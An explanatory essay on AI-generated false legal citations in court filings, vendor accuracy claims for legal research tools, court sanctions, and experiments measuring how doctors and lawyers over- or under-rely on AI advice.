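In April 2026 a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which handles most prosecutions in England and Wales, decided to continue a case against a boy over something he had allegedly done when he was 11. Her written reasons referred three times to a 2024 appeal decision called *R v J*. The boy's lawyers received the document in October and discovered that the decision did not exist. The prosecutor then said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real decision from 2009, but his lawyers argued that it did not contain the principles she had cited.

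The High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but let the prosecution continue (Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*). The judges held that the real question was whether her statements of law were wrong, and they rejected the boy's criticisms of those statements.

The judgment does not mention AI. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) cites a *Guardian* report that the citation is thought to have come from an AI summary in an internet search. The CPS said only that the error arose from legal research on the internet. The case became number 101 in Lee's collection, so an entry there can rest on a newspaper report rather than a court's finding.

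If the *Guardian* is right, the prosecutor may never have chosen to use an AI tool. Something similar may have happened to a trainee barrister in 2025 who supplied five false citations. She accepted that they might have come from AI summaries of Google or Safari search results, according to Law360's *England and Wales High Court rebukes lawyers for non-existent AI-generated authorities* (2025).

### Real cases that do not say what is claimed

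Looking up *R v J* would have exposed the error at once. Looking up a case helps much less when the case is real but the description of it is false. In January 2026 a lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery, filed a brief with both kinds of error. After the other side complained, he admitted that he had used AI to revise the text without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version.

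In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), the judge ordered the lawyer and his firm to explain themselves. According to the order, the correction to the brief removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the inaccurate descriptions. For example, the brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for the idea that people who manage a company on behalf of others almost always share its financial interests. *Perconti* is a real decision, but it is about using a company's money for personal benefit and does not contain that idea. The lawyer had insisted that his authorities were real and supported his arguments.

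*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the AI search tool he used. He had left the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal.

A citation can also be real and accurately described but still useless to the person relying on it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests of legal AI should check whether the source supports the claim for the right place, date and kind of court. For example, a Nebraska ruling on state contract law does not bind a judge in Texas. A decision that was sound in 2020 may have lost its force since, and a lawyer might not learn this from a citator, because citators often mislabel how later courts treated a case.

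### Products that look up cases first

To reduce invented cases, the companies that sell legal databases built products that first search for documents and then have the model write its answer from them, instead of relying only on what it learned in training. Doctors' AI literature tools use the same method, called retrieval-augmented generation.

The search may return documents that use similar words but come from the wrong state or period, or the model may misread the right document. Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It named a real case, but another judge had written the opinion. In another answer, it applied an abortion-law standard that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited a real decision that was still in force but described the old standard.

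In the spring of 2024, Magesh and colleagues ran the first systematic test of these products. They prepared 202 questions and registered them in advance so that they could not choose questions to suit the results. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on place or time, 30 concerned simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers read every answer and counted it as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the point. A second reader checked 48 answers and agreed with the original grade 85% of the time.

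Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%. Just over a sixth of Lexis+ AI's answers contained a hallucination, compared with a third of Westlaw's. One of Westlaw's hallucinations reversed the holding of a Supreme Court ruling on loan fraud. The remaining answers from both products were incomplete, meaning that the program refused to answer, did not address the question or gave no sources.

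A third product, Ask Practical Law AI, also hallucinated on just over a sixth of the questions. But it gave incomplete answers to 62% of them, largely because it searched only articles by its owner's staff lawyers, and nearly half of its remaining answers contained a hallucination.

All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT, when it was used without a database. The rates don't show how often the products would hallucinate on lawyers' everyday questions, because the researchers chose many of the test questions to probe known weaknesses. A single false statement was also enough for a whole answer to count as a hallucination. This put Westlaw at a disadvantage because its answers were longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

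### From "hallucination-free" to "trust but verify"

The companies had promised more than this. In early 2024 an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". Magesh and colleagues point out that the LexisNexis claim was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. By that standard, a program that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question would also be free of hallucinations, even when the case was irrelevant.

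LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* used archived web pages to trace how vendors changed their promises about hallucinations. LexisNexis changed "Hallucination-Free" to "Trustworthy" citations in the title of a 2024 blog post and deleted the opening paragraph. Thomson Reuters began to write about minimizing hallucinations, and vLex adopted the motto "trust but verify". Some vendors had been careful from the start. Thomson Reuters had told lawyers to check sources even while it was claiming to avoid hallucinations, and the start-up Harvey published its own error rates.

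At least one lawyer had taken LexisNexis's promise literally. After citing false authorities, the lawyer quoted it to the court as a reason for relying on Lexis+ AI, and the court imposed a $3,500 fine. Newer slogans are more honest, but they also leave customers to catch the errors. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that, as recently as October 2026, a federal court was reviewing filings whose author admitted taking legal points from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

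### How well the tools work now

The 2024 figures are now out of date. LLRX calls it foolish to cite them against today's products, which, like general-purpose models, are much more accurate. But *Commit or Abstain?* cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall. GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, invented citations more often than the best version from mid-2024. Charlotin's view that better tools explain the recent fall in cases could still be right, because a tool that looks up each citation can improve even if the model's memory does not.

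The strongest models now make errors that look more like a weak lawyer's. Hicks describes a 2026 test by Harvey in which models wrote legal briefs. The best ones cited real cases, but they sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

Better tools may also make lawyers less careful. If a tool invents only one citation in 1,000, a lawyer who uses it to file 30 briefs with 30 citations each would get about one invented citation, on average, across all 30 briefs.

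Chance that none of the 900 citations is invented = 0.999^900 = about 41%

A lawyer who checked every citation in all 30 briefs would have a good chance of finding nothing wrong, and might reasonably wonder whether checking was worth the time. But if 1,000 lawyers each filed one such brief, about 30 of the briefs would contain an invented case.

### Sanctions and disclosure rules

Courts have mostly responded by punishing the people who sign the filings. In February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that five lawyers on one side of a case had broken Rule 11 by signing filings with fabricated or misrepresented authority, though it gave one of them no further penalty. Judges are often more lenient with lawyers who admit their mistakes. In August, federal judge Choe-Groves (2026) only warned a lawyer who had recognized how serious his mistake was, and contrasted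 him with Schwartz, who had kept silent.

English judges have threatened harsher penalties than they have imposed. In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025), the High Court dealt with false citations in two cases, including the trainee barrister's. It referred lawyers to their regulators but did not start contempt proceedings. The judge warned that penalties could include contempt of court and referral to the police. The Crown prosecutor cited *R v J* ten months later.

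It is hard to tell whether sanctions work. The number of known cases grew enormously after *Mata*, despite the publicity, but so did the use of AI. The number fell in 2026, after courts had imposed many more sanctions, but the tools had also improved by then. Nobody seems to have compared similar courts with and without heavy penalties. Penalties probably deter lawyers more than people who represent themselves, who have no license to lose and may never have heard of *Mata*.

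By May 2024, more than 25 federal judges had issued orders that required disclosure of AI use or limited it, according to Magesh and colleagues. The American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that a judge in Delaware ordered one party to certify its future use of AI. Disclosure can alert a judge to look more closely, but it does not show whether a citation is real. A disclosure requirement will also miss someone who copied a case from a search page without realizing that AI had written the summary.

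Professional bodies in California, New York and Florida published guidance on AI in 2023 and 2024. The State Bar of California has since proposed a more specific rule to require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. An advantage of this rule is that it would apply whatever tool the lawyer used. In England, an advisory body has recommended that witnesses in civil cases declare that AI did not write the substance of their statements, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026).

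*Amending Rule 11 for the Generative AI Era* (2026) proposes removing the "safe harbor" for hallucinations, a period in which a lawyer can withdraw a faulty filing before the other side asks the court for sanctions. This would increase the risk of sanctions for carelessness, but it could backfire because it would also remove a reason to withdraw false citations quickly, as Castel wished the *Mata* lawyers had done.

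### Firm rules and citation checks

Employers' own rules have also failed in some well-known cases. The CPS said it had a strict policy requiring people to check AI's work for accuracy. After the *R v J* error, it reminded staff to cite cases only from trusted legal sources. It had already admitted in July 2026 that it had put invented cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* describes how a junior barrister carried the false citations from a CPS document into a second one. These failures can't show how many errors such rules prevent, because a false citation removed before filing leaves no public trace.

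Software can now do the simplest check, which is looking up whether a cited case exists. Free Law Project, where Hicks works, has a free page where anyone can look up a case by its citation. Since 2024 it has also offered developers a service that compares every citation in a document with more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it can't find. Either tool could have warned Schwartz about *Varghese*. Even a large collection has gaps, so a flag doesn't prove that a case is invented, but it is a reason to obtain the opinion before citing it.

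Checking whether a case supports the point still takes a careful reading, as Hicks notes. Looking up 30 citations at a minute each takes half an hour, but reading 30 opinions at 15 minutes each takes seven and a half hours, which may be more time than the AI saved. A lawyer could closely read only the cases on which the argument depends, but would then have to cite fewer cases or accept some risk with the others.

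As with doctors' AI literature tools, checking the cited sources won't reveal a relevant one that the program left out. Checking a random sample of all American case law wouldn't help either, because almost nothing in it would be relevant to a particular dispute. To find out whether an AI tool has overlooked an unfavorable decision, a lawyer has to search separately, preferably with a different tool.

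## Experiments on correcting reliance on AI

Courts and employers tell professionals to check AI's work carefully, but a rule alone can't make the check effective. Williams (2026) argues in *From Process to Evidence* that New York's court rules and bar guidance on AI call for reviews, policies and training in place of evidence that nobody has yet gathered, such as how often a given tool fails at a given task. In a 2026 Mississippi case, a lawyer filed invented material even though the firm had a written policy of verifying AI output.

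Researchers can test ways of correcting people's reliance on AI by giving them AI advice that is sometimes wrong and recording how they use it. Many of these experiments involve doctors, and others recruit volunteers online.

### Scoring reliance

Suppose an AI tool gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. A user accepts 72 of the right answers and rejects 8 of the wrong ones.

Right advice followed = 72 ÷ 80 = 90%

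Wrong advice rejected = 8 ÷ 20 = 40%

A perfectly calibrated user would score 100% on both measures. Someone who accepts every answer scores 100% and 0%, and someone who accepts 80% of answers at random scores about 80% and 20%. Neither can tell right answers from wrong ones, and their two scores add up to about 100%. This user's scores add up to 130%, which shows some ability to tell them apart.

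Now suppose the company adds a warning that the AI makes mistakes, and the user becomes more suspicious:

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 72 of 80 (90%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Wrong advice rejected | 8 of 20 (40%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 12 | 9 |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 8 | 20 |

After the warning, the two scores still add up to 130%, so the user is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and total mistakes have risen from 20 to 29. An evaluation that counted only over-reliance would show just the improvement. The warning could still be worthwhile if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. For example, a lawyer might gladly look up 12 more genuine cases to keep three invented ones out of court.

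### Doctors who received wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan asked 44 doctors to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT. They randomly chose half the doctors to receive advice with deliberate errors in three cases. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the doctors who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5%. Those figures average all six cases, but only three contained errors in the advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the wrong advice lowered the share of right diagnoses by about 29 percentage points in the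 cases where it appeared. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Twenty hours of training was not enough to protect these doctors, but the trial can't show whether the training helped because it had no untrained group.

Long experience seems to protect people better, though not completely. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the program's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

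Wrong advice did much less damage in a trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without an AI model. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists did harm by adopting an erroneous AI prediction in only 12 of 5,264 observations. Harm was rare mainly because the model made only 120 errors, a tenth of which led to harm.

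Doctors at work may also defer to AI less than doctors in an experiment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients in which a chatbot prepared assessments for doctors. The researchers could not reliably tell which notes came from doctors who had this help. That is good evidence that doctors did not copy the assessments wholesale, but the comparison could easily miss a few doctors who each accepted one bad suggestion.

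### Explanations, citations and confidence scores

If people accept wrong advice because they can't see the reasons for it, explanations should help them reject it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested four ways of presenting an AI diagnosis: with a confidence score, a heat map of the important parts of the image, similar images, or a written explanation from a language model. In the study, 623 members of the public tried to distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming skin conditions from photographs.

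For the public, written explanations strengthened the effect of both good and bad advice. They raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the program was right, compared with 8.6 for the confidence score alone, and lowered it by 21.1 points when the program was wrong, compared with 14.6. Written explanations still gave the largest average improvement because the program was right on ten of every 12 images. At these rates, they would do worse than the score alone if the program were right less than about 58% of the time.

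Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, however the researchers presented it. Xu, in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, says that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while other people may treat it as part of the evidence. This is plausible, and medical students deferred to the AI more than the physicians did on the same task. But without AI the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much. Written explanations did clearly benefit physicians by bringing their confidence closer to their accuracy than it had been without AI.

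In another experiment, explanations failed to protect doctors from an AI program that researchers had deliberately biased. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure, and the biased program lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points even with explanations. The explanations may have failed because, according to a review of earlier work in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance only when they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it.

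Citations should make an AI's answer easier to check, since a doctor can read the sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians then saw an answer from an AI tool called CORA with its sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

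This is close to the test that McKibbon and colleagues gave doctors who searched PubMed. Those doctors corrected 38.5% of their wrong answers and abandoned 18.5% of their right ones. Chanda's physicians corrected 51% (110 of 215) and abandoned only 4% (23 of 521). The comparison is rough because Chanda's physicians were answering questions in their own specialty, but on this evidence a written answer with sources did not mislead doctors more often than a list of articles did.

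The physicians' opinion of the sources had a strong connection with what they did when they and CORA disagreed:

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

It was reasonable for doctors to give weight to the sources, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where a majority of raters found a supporting source and on 65.8% of the others. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, most doctors gave up a right one. The researchers didn't randomly assign good and bad sources, so some of the effect may have arisen because doctors who already found CORA's answer convincing were readier to see support for it.

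Lawyers have the same difficulty when AI cites real cases that don't support its point. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described AI answers from Westlaw and Lexis that sounded reasonable but often cited decisions for principles those decisions did not contain.

A confidence score is quicker to read than a source, but it helps only if it is lower when the AI is wrong. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested chatbots on Indian contract law and measured how often they gave wrong verdicts while rating their confidence at nine or ten out of ten. The rate was 6.7% for ChatGPT, 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI, which often applied rules that lawmakers had since amended. A lawyer who checked only the low-confidence answers would have missed all these errors.

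### Making people think first

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, or interrupts them before they accept the AI's answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, lists cognitive forcing among the methods with positive effects.

Xu and colleagues had half of their participants answer before seeing the AI's advice. The others saw the advice first, then reconsidered with it hidden. Both groups were about equally accurate in the end, but seeing the advice first seemed to leave more people right only when the AI was right. Among physicians who read written explanations, the share of such people was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors answer first, which is easy to do and may help. Their evidence is thin, though, because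 each person saw only two or three wrong predictions from the AI.

Answering first is not a complete remedy. The physicians in Chanda's study all answered first but still gave up their own correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The type of prompt can also matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people looked for errors in an AI's plan and draft for a piece of writing. Their judgments were most accurate with prompts about the plan's assumptions, and adding "what if" prompts made them less accurate. With "what if" prompts alone, they were less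 accurate than with no prompts.

A gentler design shows people the AI's two best answers and leaves them to choose. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions from a low-confidence subset. Compared with working alone, people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI's answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. The researchers interpreted this as over-reliance. But on the questions the AI got wrong, people did no worse than when working alone, a better result than most of the other remedies achieved.

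### Warnings and rewards

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways to correct reliance on AI in a randomized experiment with 400 online participants. The participants answered difficult logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in a jar. They then received advice from GPT-4o, some of it wrong, and answered again. One group saw a disclaimer urging them to verify the advice. Another saw highlighting on words where the model's uncertainty was high, and a third got hints instead of a direct answer. A control group saw only the advice.

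The remedies reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people rely less on the AI's advice overall, including when it was good. Only the disclaimer improved the balance between relying too much and too little, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance, and hints took people significantly longer to use. Participants' confidence also tended to rise more after a wrong decision about whether to rely on the AI than after a right one.

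Changing how an AI presents its advice can lead people to follow more of it, both right and wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting advice that was right 75% of the time. Between the presentation people relied on least and the one they relied on most, the share of right advice they followed rose from 68% to 77%, while the share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 44% to 36%. They agreed with the AI more often but were hardly any better at telling when it was right.

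Publishing a tool's overall error rate would probably shift reliance in much the same way. Users would learn how suspicious to be in general, but not which answers to suspect. Separate rates for each kind of task would be more useful. Williams found that New York's court officials, bar associations and legal aid groups had asked for such figures, and that almost none existed for legal work. Feedback on a user's own results could be more specific still, but in the spreadsheet trials it reduced overconfidence without significantly reducing errors.

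Paying people for accuracy has produced more encouraging results. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice almost eliminated people's willingness to admit that they did not know an answer, even though the advice was usually wrong. When the researchers paid for accuracy, people asked for advice less often, overrode it more and gave more right answers. The researchers compare this with a 2000 study in which people made fewer errors from following automated advice when they were held accountable for accuracy.

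These experiments can't show that rewards improve calibration. When most advice is wrong, people do better by ignoring more of it, even if they can't tell which parts are wrong. Rewards might also make people reject a tool that is usually right. Doctors and lawyers already face malpractice claims, and courts can also sanction lawyers.

### When the AI is better than the person checking it

Rules that require human review assume that the reviewer will remove more errors than they add. This was not so in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where people rejected wrong advice in 9.7% of trials and right advice in 20.8%. If each rejection of wrong advice counts as a right answer:

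Accuracy if people had accepted everything = 75%

Accuracy after their overrides = 75% − 20.8% + 9.7% = 63.9%

About two overrides in three made the result worse.

The physicians in Chanda's study were specialists, and they too would have done better by always accepting CORA's answer. The study's counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, compared with 82.6% for the physicians after seeing its advice. CORA alone was right in 171 cases, and the physician alone in 48. The physicians rejected right advice 61 times and accepted wrong advice in place of their own right answer only 17 times, so under-reliance lowered their accuracy more than the false reliance that the study's title warns of.

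Other trials had similar results. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 and found no significant improvement in their reasoning. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who used conventional resources. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarized in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they used it for a first or a second opinion. But physicians with AI were not clearly better than AI alone.

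These results do not show that a hospital could do without doctors, because the AI in such trials answers questions already written up, and a patient may not know which symptoms to mention. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (Du, Paluch and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 1,298 members of the public and ten medical scenarios. The language models did well alone, but people who used them were no better than a control group at deciding what care to seek, and worse at identifying the condition. One reason was that users gave the models incomplete information.

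Overriding the AI improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the AI when they disagree. A hospital or law firm could test this by keeping both answers and having someone independent judge a sample of the disagreements. It might learn that its staff should override the AI freely on some kinds of question and rarely on others.

### How far the comparison with older tools holds

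Some researchers see continuity between AI and earlier technology. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, write that AI systems for monitoring patients do not seem very different from the algorithms that intensive care units have used for decades. They were not writing about chatbots, but *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) applies older research on automation bias, from aviation, medicine and the military, to language models. It adds that fluent explanations make the models' advice more credible. Williams uses Lee and See's account of trust in automation to interpret lawyers' duties when they use AI. The experiments support this view with respect to people's behavior. Dratsch's radiologists followed a simulated AI product much as earlier radiologists had been influenced by what older mammography software marked or left unmarked.

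Others think the tools themselves are too different from earlier ones. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) calls it a "categorical error" to treat generative AI as a database of verified legal authorities, because the AI produces likely text. Lawyers who used Lexis in 1980 had to read the cases it returned to benefit from it, but a lawyer can now use a finished paragraph from AI without reading anything else, and checking the paragraph may take more effort than the AI saves. The one doctor in Du's study reported that checking GPT-4's responses took more effort than diagnosing without it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

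Williams rejects the comparison with technology-assisted review of documents. Lawyers can sample the documents the software rejected, but a generated brief does not come from a fixed collection they could sample. One invented case in a brief is also a different kind of failure from missing 5% of the relevant documents.

Williams is right that sampling one brief can't reveal what it omits. But someone could measure omissions by giving a tool 200 research questions with known leading cases and counting how often it missed one, and Williams calls for measured error rates of this kind. The problem is also not new, since the lawyers in the STAIRS test could not see what their searches had missed either. We can learn little about it from the experiments on reliance, because they mostly gave people an answer to accept or reject and did not test whether a second search or a validation sample would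 have helped.

Unlike a citator or a search engine, AI can also check other AI's work at very little cost. Williams cites a 2026 test by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson in which the most sensitive system found 83% of the errors planted in legal briefs, but flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. It was much better at finding invented cases than real cases that the brief had misrepresented, which human readers also struggle to catch. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* warns that when several AI agents work in sequence, one agent's error can become the next one's starting point before any person sees it.

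Perhaps the hardest difference to manage is how fast AI changes. *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes AI from other automation because it learns and can behave unexpectedly. *Not someone, but something* (Beger, 2025) argues that doctors can't adjust their trust in a model when developers change it without telling them. Researchers can rarely plan, run and publish a trial before a newer model replaces the one they tested. The Pakistani trial used GPT-4o and Chanda's used Llama 4 Scout, and developers have since released far stronger models.

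Older tools changed too, and studies of mammography software took years to catch up with new versions. A hospital can reduce the problem by keeping one version of a model until it has tested the next, but it would go without improvements while it waits. The trials' findings about people may hold for longer than a model's error rate, but they could change too. If the newest models make one error where GPT-4o made ten, their users will have fewer chances to be misled, but also less practice at noticing errors.
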